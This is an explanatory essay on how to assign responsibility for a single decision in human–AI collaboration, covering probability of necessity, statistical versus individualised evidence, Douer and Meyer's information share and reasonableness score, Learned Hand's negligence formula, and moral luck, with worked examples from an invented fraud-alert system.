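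Knowing how the harm comes about can be more useful than counting any number of cases. In the example system, overriding an alert is a mistake only if the item is a signal, and complying is a mistake only if it is noise. No item can be both, so if harm means a wrong decision, the second column applies, and no harm that followed an override would have happened without it. In intensive care, the first column may be closer to the truth, because some patients are so ill that they will die whatever the nurse does about the alarm. Yet the two rates of harm could be the same in both settings.

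Courts have sometimes used a simpler rule, under which a factor is more likely than not the cause if it at least doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl's lower limit shows that the probability of necessity must be above 50% when the risk more than doubles, as long as the comparison is fair. But Dawid and Musio point out that the probability can also be above 50% when the risk hasn't doubled. In the invented example, the risk is only 1.6 times as high after an override, and the probability could still be 90%. A court that dismissed the claim because the risk hadn't doubled would be treating a lack of proof that the override caused the harm as proof that it didn't.

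#### When the person chose the action

All this assumes a randomised comparison, but the operator in a real case chose to override. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) illustrates the problem with Ann, who took an aspirin and lost her headache within half an hour. In an imaginary trial, 30% of people recover that quickly with aspirin and 12% without it, which would put the probability that the aspirin cured her at 60% or more. But perhaps Ann takes aspirin only when she feels really bad. In that case, her taking it suggests that her headache was a bad one, and the trial's 12% may be too high for her.

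Dawid and colleagues conclude that we may apply the trial to Ann only under three conditions. The treated and untreated people in the trial must be comparable, and Ann must be comparable with them. We must also know enough about her that her decision to take the aspirin gives us no further information about how she would have responded. An external observer will find this last condition hard to meet for Ann, and probably even harder to meet for an operator. A good operator overrides an alert because of something about that item, so the override is evidence that the item was unusual.

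People's own choices can sometimes narrow the range instead of widening it. Tian and Pearl describe a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who had chosen to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. The trial alone shows only that the probability of necessity is at least 12.5%. Tian and Pearl add records of 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Of the 1,000 who took it, 2 died, and of the 1,000 who didn't, 28 died.

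According to the trial, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. Among the patients who avoided the drug, 28 died. They account for all the deaths that would have happened without it, so the two drug-takers who died must otherwise have lived. The probability of necessity for Mr. A is therefore 100%.

This is an important exception, because here group statistics do settle a single case, but it is very fragile. Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers, and they assume no sampling error. If the trial had implied 29 deaths without the drug instead of 28, the lower limit would have dropped from 100% to 50%. To get such a result, a company would also need a randomised trial of overriding and records of voluntary overrides, both from the same kinds of cases.

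### Choosing a reference class

More information about each case can also narrow the range. Suppose half the transfers in the invented experiment were large and half were small, with the following results.

| Transfers | Harm after override | Harm after compliance | Lowest possible probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 12% | 2% | 83% |
| Small | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| All | 8% | 5% | 37.5% |

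If the harmful override involved a large transfer, the probability that it was necessary for the harm is at least 83%. If it involved a small one, the experimental results are compatible with any probability from 0 to 100%. The breakdown by transfer size raises the lower limit even if nobody recorded the size of this transfer. Three quarters of harmful overrides involve large transfers, so the lower limit is three quarters of 83%, or about 62%, compared with the original 37.5%. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower limits from the characteristics that researchers record in their studies. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) made similar use of incomplete knowledge about which variables affect which.

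The same override now has three different lower limits, and it would have more if we considered the time of day, the customer's history or the analyst's experience. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, the statistics differ from class to class, and the event itself does not determine which class we should use.

The problem arises even for a much simpler question about the example system, which is how often decisions like this one are wrong. About 9% of all the operator's decisions are wrong. The figure is 22% for decisions to override an alert, but only about 5% for overrides with a reading of −1.5 or lower. A critic of the operator could cite the 22% and a defender the 5%, and both would be correct.

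Using the narrowest class that fits the event favours the defender here, and rightly, because the reading is clearly relevant to whether the override was sensible. But the number of cases falls quickly as the class narrows. Only about 4 items in 1,000 produce both an alert and a reading of −1.5 or lower. If we also require the same analyst, the same kind of customer and the same hour of the day, the class may contain only the event itself. Douer and Meyer recognise this difficulty with rare malfunctions, which happen too seldom for sound statistics.

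An investigator therefore has to judge which features matter, and that takes some understanding of how the system and the operator work. Dawid and Musio likewise require data from people "sufficiently like Juanita", and no formula can determine when two people are sufficiently alike.

### Statistical evidence in court

Even if everyone agreed on the class and the statistics clearly favored one conclusion, many people would still feel that something was missing from a court verdict based on the statistics alone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and no one can testify about whether a spectator called A paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A didn't pay is 50.1%.

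In a civil case, the side with the more probable story is supposed to win. The organisers should therefore win against A and, since the evidence is the same for everybody, against each of the other 999 spectators. They could collect 1,000 entrance fees from a crowd in which 499 people had already paid. In Cohen's later version of the example, the management picks someone at random from the seats and sues them.

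In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) tried to explain what is missing. In one of her examples, a taxi weaving across the road causes Mrs. Smith to crash and break both legs. She couldn't see its colour, but six out of ten taxis in town that night belonged to the Red Cab company. In another, two men independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other 5. A single pellet kills the victim, and nobody can tell whose it was, but the probability that it came from the first man's gun is 95%. Thomson mentions a survey in which over two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95% or lower, so the probability alone could be enough to convict the first man of murder. She expects her readers to be as uneasy about this verdict as about one against Red Cab.

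According to Thomson, people want individualised evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening and it had turned into a drunken brawl, that would help explain why one of them was weaving across the road. The company's 60% share of taxis has neither kind of connection with the crash.

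Thomson denies that individualised evidence is better simply because it is more reliable, and accepts that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, her own explanation is that a court relying on bare statistics would be right only by luck. Philosophers have since proposed many other explanations, several of which Ross surveys. Ross also reports that psychologists have confirmed that people are reluctant to rely on bare statistics, which they call the Wells effect.

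The manager's argument about the analyst has the same weakness. The 42% would have been the same whether this analyst studied the transfer for ten minutes or paid it no attention. The analyst's reading of −1.5 is individualised evidence, because it was part of what led to the override. A log of the screens the analyst opened and a note giving the reason for the decision are also individualised evidence.

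The manager's argument is worse than the case against Red Cab in one respect. The 60% is a probability that the company's taxi caused the crash, so a court willing to rely on bare statistics could act on it. The 42% is a ratio between two amounts of uncertainty over thousands of decisions, not the probability that the analyst caused the loss or that anything else happened that day. Even someone who accepts statistical evidence would have no reason to use it as a verdict.

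### What averages can still contribute

Some legal scholars think the distinction between statistical and individual evidence is mostly an illusion. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all judgements about single cases depend on generalisations. When a witness says a taxi was red, we believe them because people with normal eyesight usually get colours right. If people usually got colours wrong at night, testimony about the colour of a taxi seen at night would be very weak evidence.

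Schauer's point applies to the override, since we could not interpret the evidence about the operator without using averages. The reading of −1.5 is strong evidence of noise only because we know from many earlier items that such readings are much more common for noise than for signals. The alert is informative only because we know how often the system is right. Douer and Meyer's measures for single events use these same rates.

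The problem with the manager's argument is that this particular average measures how much actions vary, and the manager wanted to know about one loss. Using an average is not itself the problem, and other averages are far more relevant. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, write that "scientists generalize while courts particularize", and they separate expert evidence about general facts from expert evidence that applies those facts to the person in court. An expert may be able to give the first kind and have no sound basis for the second.

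General facts help establish what an operator should have expected. In the example system, 28% of alerts are false, so an operator with strong evidence against an alert has good reason to doubt it. In the cheese factory, false alerts were so rare that it was sensible for a worker to trust one, even though doing so ruined the milk.

Average measures can also show what an operator was able to do. If tests find that trained analysts using the same screen can't tell false alerts from true ones, it would be unfair to expect this analyst to have done so. A low human share is weaker evidence of inability, because analysts who never override alerts may be unable to spot the false ones or may have stopped looking. A test of detection sensitivity can distinguish between the two.

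The human share is most useful for judging the organisation. Suppose that a bank's job description makes analysts responsible for every decision, but their share, calculated from the bank's records, is close to 0. The bank decided what analysts see, how long they have for each alert and what happens to them if they disagree with the system. Thomson allows that statistics can be individualised evidence when they have the right causal connection to the case. Her example is an employer whose workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population, since an intention to discriminate would explain both the statistics and the rejection of a particular applicant. Similarly, a badly designed role would explain both the analysts' low share and why this analyst let a harmful decision through.

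The low share alone doesn't prove that the design was bad, since obeying every alert may be the best policy. But an employer that knows its analysts change almost nothing should explain why it still names them as the people responsible. Douer and Meyer mention an existing term for employees in this position, "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

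## Measuring whose information shaped one decision

The operator who overrode the alert had two pieces of evidence that conflicted, the alert and their own reading. Douer and Meyer designed their first single-event measure, the information share, to show how much the operator's own evidence, rather than the system's, shaped the final estimate of what was probably true.

The information share doesn't depend on what the operator did next or on the outcome. If the operator had seen the same reading and accepted the item, the share would be the same.

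### Three probabilities for one item

The calculation compares three posterior probabilities that the item is a signal. The first uses only the system's evidence, the second only the human's, and the third uses both. All three start from the prior probability of 20%.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely that evidence is for a signal as for noise:

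odds after both = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the alert × likelihood ratio of the reading

An alert is about 10 times as likely for a signal as for noise, so the alert alone raises the odds of a signal to about 2.6, a probability of 72%. The operator's reading of −1.5 is 29 times as likely for noise as for a signal, so on its own it lowers the odds to less than 0.01, a probability of about 1%. With both pieces of evidence, the odds are about 0.09, a probability of 8%.

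### From probabilities to a share

Douer and Meyer then measure how far the combined estimate is from each of the other two. They use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap, for example when one gives a 100% probability to a signal and the other gives a 100% probability to noise.

To find the distance between two distributions P and Q, we first average them to get M. We then calculate how much information we would lose by using M in place of P, and in place of Q. This loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KLD), measured in bits. The distance is the square root of the average loss:

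KLD(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P / M)

D(P, Q) = √[½ KLD(P‖M) + ½ KLD(Q‖M)]

The combined estimate is 8% and the system's is 72%, so the probability of a signal under M is 40%. The two losses are 0.38 and 0.30 bits. Their average is 0.34, and the square root of that average gives a distance of 0.58. The same steps give a distance of 0.16 between the combined estimate and the operator's estimate of 1%.

The information share is the first distance as a fraction of the two together:

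information share = D(both, system alone) / [D(both, system alone) + D(both, human alone)]

The share is 0 if the combined estimate equals the system's, because the human's evidence changed nothing, and 1 if it equals the human's, because the alert changed nothing. In the override, the share is 79% (the rounded distances give 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or 78%). The operator supplied most of the information behind this estimate because the reading was unusually strong, even though the system is better at telling signals from noise over many items.

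The reading was also misleading, because the item was a signal. The information share counts misleading evidence the same way as helpful evidence, so 79% doesn't mean the operator was 79% at fault.

### Three alerts and one average

The first row of the table shows Douer and Meyer's event. The other two rows show new calculations for alerts with different readings in the same system.

| Operator's reading | Signal probability from the alert alone | From the reading alone | From both | Distance from system's estimate | Distance from operator's estimate | Information share |
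|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 72% | 1% | 8% | 0.58 | 0.16 | 79% |
| 0.75 | 72% | 20% | 72% | 0 | 0.45 | 0% |
| 3 | 72% | 88% | 99% | 0.35 | 0.19 | 64% |

A reading of 0.75 is halfway between the averages for noise and signals, so it is evidence for neither. The operator learned nothing from looking at the item, and the estimate comes entirely from the alert. A reading of 3 is strong evidence of a signal and adds to the evidence from the alert.

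The average human share in this system is 42%, whichever of these alerts we investigate. It depends on how much actions vary, while the information share depends on what moved a probability, so the average human share is not the mean of the information shares for all the events. In the Israeli cheese factory, a worker's memory of whether a container was empty always changed the probability slightly, so every alert there had an information share above 0. But the change was never large enough to alter the best action, so the average human share was 0.

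### How much depends on the choice of distance

The readings −1.5 and 3 are equally strong evidence, the first for noise and the second for a signal. But the operator gets 79% for the first and 64% for the second, because the Jensen-Shannon distance depends on where the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 as well as on the strength of the evidence.

Other reasonable scales give different percentages. Without the square root, the shares would be 93% and 77%. If we measured distances in the logarithm of the odds, where equally strong evidence always has the same effect, both would be 59%. Douer and Meyer point out that their distance is symmetric, always lies between 0 and 1, and is common in genome comparison and computer security. These properties make it convenient, but they don't make it the right scale for responsibility. On all three scales, the operator supplied more than half of the information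 in the override and none of it when the reading was 0.75, so those conclusions seem fairly safe, unlike the exact figure of 79%.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that a ratio also hides how much evidence there was in total. Suppose the system's evidence alone would raise the probability from 20% to 21%, the human's alone would raise it to 23%, and both together would raise it to 24%. The human's information share is then 74%, close to the figure for the override, although neither party's evidence changed the probability much. The distances are only 0.03 and 0.01. Douer and Meyer therefore recommend reporting both distances along with the ratio.

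### An ideal operator and a real one

The 8% in the override is what a perfectly rational operator would have concluded, but we don't know what the actual operator concluded. Douer and Meyer say that the measure is a benchmark, that people do not always reason optimally, and that investigators usually see a person's actions but not the beliefs behind them. This is partly why they added a second measure, which evaluates the action.

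Even experts' reasoning can fall far short of the ideal. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's predictions. Judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, the AI's predictions were more accurate than the estimates of 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance.

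Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to their own assessment and to the AI's evidence. Each weight multiplies the log odds from its source before the two are added, and an ideal reasoner would give both a weight of 1. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave their own assessment a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26.

The next table applies these weights to the three alerts. These are new calculations, and fraud analysts might weigh evidence quite differently from radiologists.

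| Operator's reading | Signal probability, ideal operator | Signal probability, radiologists' weights | Information share, ideal operator | Information share, radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 8% | 3% | 79% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 72% | 35% | 0% | 69% |
| 3 | 99% | 91% | 64% | 82% |

The middle row is the most troubling. An ideal operator whose own reading favours neither side relies on the alert and accepts the item. An operator with the radiologists' weights mostly disregards the alert, estimates a 35% chance that the item is a signal, and rejects it, because accepting is worthwhile only at 40% or above. If the item is a signal, the loss comes from how this operator treated the alert, yet the information share calculated by Douer and Meyer's method would still be 0%.

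Investigators could get closer to the real figure if operators recorded one estimate before seeing the alert and another afterwards. Some of the radiologists did this for the same patients. But few workplaces are likely to ask for two estimates per decision, and writing down the first might change the second.

### When the human and the system share evidence

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios is correct only if the alert and the reading are independent once we know whether the item is a signal or noise. Douer and Meyer assume this in their example.

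The assumption of independence fails when the person and the AI use the same information. In the radiology experiment, the AI and the radiologists saw the same X-ray, and their estimates tended to rise and fall together even among patients with the same correct diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists still behaved as if the two estimates were independent. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that counting shared evidence twice can make people's decisions worse than they would be without AI.

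An investigator who wrongly assumed independence would make the same mistake. Suppose the operator had already seen some of what triggered the alert with a reading of 3, so that the alert should carry only half its usual weight. The correct combined probability would then be 96% instead of 99%, and the operator's information share would be 70% instead of 64%. If the operator had already seen everything the system used, the alert would add nothing and the share would be 100%, even though the system had found the evidence too. If instead the system had already used everything the operator saw, the share would be 0%.

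Overlap also affects how we should interpret a share of 50%. The formula gives 50% whenever the two sources separately lead to the same probability, which Douer and Meyer interpret as an equal contribution. In the example system, this happens at a reading of about 2.3, when the alert and the reading would each give 72% alone and 96% together. The two sources are independent here, and each adds information. If they had mostly repeated each other, the combined probability would be only a little above 72%, but the share would still be 50%. With complete overlap, all three probabilities are the same, both distances are 0, and the share is undefined.

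Partial information decomposition can separate these situations. It divides information into what each source alone provides, what both provide, and what emerges only from combining them. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) used it to study whether people's final answers were correct after working with an AI. Some of the information came only from the human and none came only from the AI, so people weren't just copying the AI's answers. That result is an average over many answers. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) extends the method to single events, but the equations have no unique solution until someone chooses a definition of, for example, shared information. An investigator would therefore be replacing the assumption of independence with another disputable assumption.

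### Finding out what the operator saw

No one seems to have published an application of the information share to a real incident since 2023, or a direct criticism of it. Douer and Meyer suggest using it on the unauthorised trading that cost the Swiss bank UBS more than $2 billion in 2011, after the bank had failed to act on an internal warning. They don't provide the figures the calculation would need.

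The hardest figure to obtain is usually the operator's private reading. An ideal operator in the example system rejects a flagged item after any reading below about −0.15, so if the log shows only an alert and a rejection, the operator's information share could be anywhere from about 44% to almost 100%. If an operator saw −1.5 but remembered it as −1.0, their calculated share would fall from 79% to 69%. In an office there may be no number, only an impression that a customer's explanation sounded right, and someone would have to work out how much more often honest customers give that impression than fraudsters do.

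The investigator must also know the operator's sensitivity (d'), because it affects how strongly a given reading supports a signal. Douer and Meyer show that a reading of 1.5 is strongest as evidence of a signal when d' is also 1.5. When d' is 3, the same reading is halfway between noise and signal and provides no evidence either way.

The system's error rates are easier to get from test records, and in this case they matter less. If the system raised false alarms twice as often as the bank believed, the operator's share in the override would be about 84% instead of 79%. Douer and Meyer recommend checking how much the result changes under different assumptions whenever conditions may have been unstable. They also say future versions of the model should account for time, such as how long the operator had to decide.

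### Information, actions and payoffs

Evidence can greatly change a probability without changing what anyone does. Two other ways to score a single event focus on the action and on its expected payoff.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a ratio to measure how much a person contributes to a text written with an AI. The ratio is the information that the person's input gives about the finished text, divided by the total information in the text. We can adapt this to an alert by treating the operator's reading as the input and the action as the output, then calculating how much less surprising the action becomes once we know the reading.

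*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much a piece of information could improve the expected payoff of someone who already has the other information and uses all of it optimally. The table compares both approaches with the information share, again using new calculations and assuming an ideal operator.

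| Operator's reading | Best action | Information share | Surprise about the action that the reading removes | Expected gain from adding the reading to the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | Reject | 79% | 100% | 16 points |
| 0.75 | Accept | 0% | About 1% | 0 |
| 3 | Accept | 64% | 100% | 0 |

The three approaches give similar answers for the first two alerts and very different ones for the third. With a reading of 3, the operator would accept the item with or without the alert, so the reading fully explains the action. But the alert alone was also enough reason to accept, so the reading did not change the decision. Anyone who cites 64% as the operator's contribution to this decision should specify that it refers to the estimate.

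### When the system acts alone

If a car brakes automatically before the driver can react, Douer and Meyer set the human contribution to zero without using the formula. This makes sense as a description of who provided the information for that action, but it leaves out earlier choices, such as switching the system on, and everyone except the driver.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, analyse systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. When the AI decides a case alone and gets it wrong, they assign responsibility to both the AI and whoever designed the rule for requesting human help. They do so even if the person would have made the same mistake, because they think a responsible AI should always consider asking for help.

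Qi and colleagues also object to existing methods that tend to put more blame on whoever contributed more. They are discussing other measures, but their objection would apply to using the information share to measure blame. The operator in the override, who examined the item and found strong evidence, has a share of 79%, while an operator who never looked at the item would have no evidence to contribute and a share of 0%.

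## Judging whether the human's choice was reasonable

Douer and Meyer proposed a second single-event measure, the reasonableness score, to evaluate what the operator did with the evidence. It compares the expected value of the operator's action with that of the best available action, given everything the operator knew at the time. A score of 1 means no other action was better, and a score near 0 means the choice was far worse than the best one.

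### From expected values to a score

The expected value of an action is the average payoff it would bring over many items with the same evidence. In the override event, the combined probability of a signal was 8%, so the two actions had these values:

accept: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

reject: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

Rejecting was better by 16 points. An investigator could stop here and call the better action reasonable and the other one unreasonable. But under that rule, an action worth a hundredth of a point less than the best would be as unreasonable as a disastrous one. Douer and Meyer wanted to treat near-ties more gently, so they convert the expected values into probabilities with the softmax function, a common model of how people choose between options. For an action a with expected value U(a), the probability of choosing it is

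P(a) = e^U(a) / Σ e^U(b)

where the sum covers all available actions. The score is the probability of the chosen action divided by the probability of the best one. Both have the same sum underneath, so it cancels:

score = P(chosen) / P(best) = e^(U(chosen) − U(best))

The score therefore depends only on how far the chosen action fell short of the best one. Rejecting was the best action, so it scores 1. Accepting would have scored e^−16, or about one in nine million. The item was in fact a signal and the rejection led to a loss, but the formula has no term for the outcome. Douer and Meyer call the decision "entirely reasonable" and note that 8% of such decisions will turn out badly.

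### Why most scores are close to 0 or 1

The score falls exponentially as the shortfall grows. A shortfall of 0.7 points halves the score, 3 points reduce it to 0.05, and 4.6 points reduce it to 0.01. With the payoffs in the example, the two actions are equally good when the probability of a signal is 40%, and each percentage point away from 40% adds half a point to the difference between them. The worse action can therefore score above 0.05 only if the probability is between 34% and 46%.

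After an alert, this means readings between about −0.3 and 0, which by a new calculation occur for only about 6% of flagged items. The close decision described earlier is one of them, with a reading of −0.2 and a 38% chance of a signal. Rejecting that item was better by 1 point, so an operator who accepted it would score 0.37. For the other 94% of flagged items, the score does little more than identify the better action.

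Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their scores are "almost binary" and attribute this to the softmax function. The cause is the function combined with the size of the payoffs, and changing only the payoffs' units can produce quite different scores.

### The score depends on the units

In Douer and Meyer's example of a near-tie, the softmax probabilities are 0.56 for accepting and 0.44 for rejecting. Rejecting scores 0.44 / 0.56, which they report as 78%, though it is closer to 79%. This score corresponds to a shortfall of about 0.24 points.

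Suppose the company records the same payoffs in a currency unit worth a tenth as much. Every number becomes ten times as large, but nobody's preferences have changed, and accepting is still barely better than rejecting. The shortfall becomes 2.4 and the score falls to about 0.09. In general, multiplying all payoffs by k changes a score of s to s^k. The table shows new calculations for the near-tie and for accepting the item in the override event.

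| All payoffs multiplied by | Worse action in the near-tie | Accepting in the override event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 | 0.09 | practically 0 |

If money is measured in large enough units, even accepting an item that is 92% likely to be noise looks fairly reasonable. Two investigators who agreed on every fact could give the same action reasonableness scores of 0.85 and 0 because the first worked in hundreds of euros and the second in euros.

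Economists avoid this problem because they normally fit the function to choices that people have made. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* explains that the function has a scale parameter that multiplies all the values. As it approaches 0, all options become equally likely, and as it grows without limit, people always choose the best one. Observed choices determine only the product of this parameter and the coefficients that turn things like price or travel time into value, so researchers can set the parameter to 1 and estimate only the coefficients. Douer and Meyer's example has no observed choices and puts the payoffs straight into the formula, so leaving the parameter at 1 is an assumption about how much one point matters.

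A company could estimate the scale by testing competent operators. If they chose the worse action a quarter of the time when it was 2 points worse, a 2-point shortfall would score one third (25% divided by 75%) in any currency. But the score would measure how common a mistake is, so a bad habit that everyone shared would look reasonable. It seems better to report the shortfall itself, with its unit. "Sixteen points worse" is harder to misread than a score of 0, and changing the unit never changes which action was better.

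### What the operator should have found out

The score also takes the operator's information as given. An operator who rejects the flagged item without looking at it knows only that there was an alert, so the probability of a signal is 72%. Accepting is then worth 4.4 points and rejecting −11.6, so the rejection scores practically 0. If the log records only the alert and the rejection, this event looks the same as the override that scored 1.

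An operator who obeys every alert without looking at anything has the opposite advantage, and always scores 1. But in a negligence case, a court would also ask whether the operator should have looked. Lawyers often approach this question by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it could prevent. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of this comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947).

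In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after the crew of a tug had adjusted the mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. The man employed to look after the barge had been away for 21 hours. Two tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

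Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if the burden is smaller than the probability multiplied by the injury:

B < P × L

He did not estimate any of these numbers. He observed that barges were constantly moving in the crowded wartime harbour, which made careless work foreseeable, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court required a bargee to be aboard during working hours in daylight, unless he had an excuse, and left open whether he had to be there at night.

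The court also distinguished between the collision and the sinking. The tug's crew would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the lines, so his absence did not reduce what the barge's owner could recover for the collision. His absence did contribute to the sinking, so the owner had to bear a third of that damage.

Hand's formula and the reasonableness score give the same result for the override. Rejecting the item carried an 8% chance of being 30 points worse off than accepting it, an expected loss of 2.4 points. The only precaution against that risk was to accept the item, which carried a 92% chance of being 20 points worse off, an expected loss of 18.4 points. The burden of the precaution therefore exceeded the risk by 16 points, the same difference as before. Unlike the score, Hand's comparison doesn't depend on the currency, because changing the currency multiplies both sides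 by the same factor.

Hand's formula also applies to the decision to examine a flagged item. According to a new calculation, an ideal operator who examines the item before deciding earns about 1.4 points more on average than one who just accepts it. If the time and attention needed to examine the item are worth less than that gain, failing to examine it is careless by Hand's standard, even though obeying the alert would score 1.

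Hand offered his algebra only to make the idea clearer, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about defining negligence this way. Still, Hand faulted the bargee for being absent when there was something to find out, which the score does not measure.

### Ideal, competent and individual operators

The score compares the operator with someone who calculates perfectly, which real people often don't do. For example, an operator who gives alerts as little weight as the radiologists gave the AI's predictions rejects the item after an alert and an uninformative reading. That rejection scores almost 0 when judged by the correct probability of 72%, but it scores 1 when judged by the operator's own estimate of 35%, which makes rejecting the better choice by 2.5 points.

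Judging the choice by the operator's own estimate would excuse anyone whose beliefs were wrong enough. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that moral responsibility depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did foresee it. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about the consequences. Courts take a similar view of negligence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes their test of foreseeability as objective, and adds that a document the defendant wrote doesn't settle what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen.

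The human's choice can also be judged against what an ordinary competent professional would do, a standard between the ideal calculator and the individual's own beliefs. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains that, under the *Bolam* case, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper, provided the practice withstands logical scrutiny. If competent radiologists generally discount an AI system in a certain way, a radiologist who does the same has a reasonable defence, even though an ideal reasoner would have done better.

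The proviso about logical scrutiny is needed because a whole profession can be careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly had none. The standard can also be higher for an unusually able person. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a rule that skill or knowledge beyond what most people have counts in judging whether someone took reasonable care. An analyst who is exceptionally good at spotting fraud may therefore have to notice fraud that a colleague could reasonably miss.

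A fair standard can also allow for time pressure by asking what a competent professional would have done with the same screen, the same training and the same ten seconds. This counts the time limit as part of the situation but still holds the operator responsible for a personal habit of not reading the screen. It also directs attention to whoever decided that ten seconds were enough.

This professional standard seems the fairest way to decide whether an individual is to blame. The ideal calculator is still useful to the employer, who has a reason to change the training or the display if competent people regularly fall well short of it.

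### Whose payoffs count

The score uses the human's own payoffs for each outcome, which can differ from other people's. Douer and Meyer mention that bank employees who handle fraud alerts worry about their reputation and their supervisor's trust. An employee whose supervisor complains about every blocked customer may care more about false alarms than the bank officially does. A customer whose savings are at risk cares far more about misses.

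The table shows new calculations for these three views. The employee's payoffs are the same as the bank's, except that a false alarm subtracts 80 points instead of 10. For the customer, a miss subtracts 300 points instead of 20.

| Payoffs used | Accept if the chance of a signal is at least | Score for rejecting in the override event (8%) | Score for rejecting after an alert and an uninformative reading (72%) |
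|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 40% | 1 | practically 0 |
| Worried employee | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| Customer at risk | 6% | 0.002 | practically 0 |

Even the override that Douer and Meyer call entirely reasonable becomes unreasonable once the penalty for a miss exceeds 220 points. The score depends on value judgments as well as probabilities, so whoever sets the payoffs can determine the result.

The bank's payoffs are the obvious standard for a disciplinary hearing if the bank had explained them to its staff. They are a poor standard for judging a customer's complaint, because an employer could make almost any decision look reasonable by giving little weight to harm that falls on someone else. Hand's formula prevents this because L, the gravity of the injury, includes injury to strangers in the harbour. The employee's fear of complaints is the least plausible justification. It may still be a good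 excuse if the supervisor caused it, in which case the supervisor deserves much of the criticism.

### Moral luck

If 100 operators each receive an alert, see a reading of −1.5 and reject the item, about 92 of them will be right and 8 will cause a loss. All 100 score 1, and the unlucky eight knew and did the same things as the rest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the principle behind this equal treatment the Control Principle. Under this principle, we should morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. Two people therefore deserve the same assessment if they differ only in ways neither could control.

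Yet people rarely apply this principle consistently. Zipursky points out in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* that criminal law has traditionally punished a murderer more than someone who shoots at a person and misses. A negligent driver who injures someone is liable in tort, while an equally negligent driver who injures nobody is not. Ordinary moral judgements follow the same pattern. Philosophers disagree about whether there is such a thing as moral luck, which occurs when we correctly judge a person for something that depends significantly on factors beyond their control.

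In *Moral Luck*, Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has only a minor lapse to regret, though he was just as negligent. Similarly, someone who leaves a baby in the bath with the water running knows, while rushing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't.

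Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence we seem to judge people by multiplying their fault by the seriousness of the outcome. By that rule, the operator in the override would deserve no blame, however large the loss, because the operator was not at fault. Nagel likewise thinks that a truck driver who is entirely without fault will feel terrible about killing a child but has nothing to reproach himself for.

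Decisions under uncertainty are harder to fit into this rule, and Nagel's view of them directly opposes the idea behind the reasonableness score. He rejects the idea, which he calls tempting, that a person must always be able to make some decision, given what is known, that would make reproach inappropriate however things turned out. His reason is that "how things turn out determines what he has done". His examples include revolutionaries who would have been heroes if they had succeeded, and who bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of their followers when they failed.

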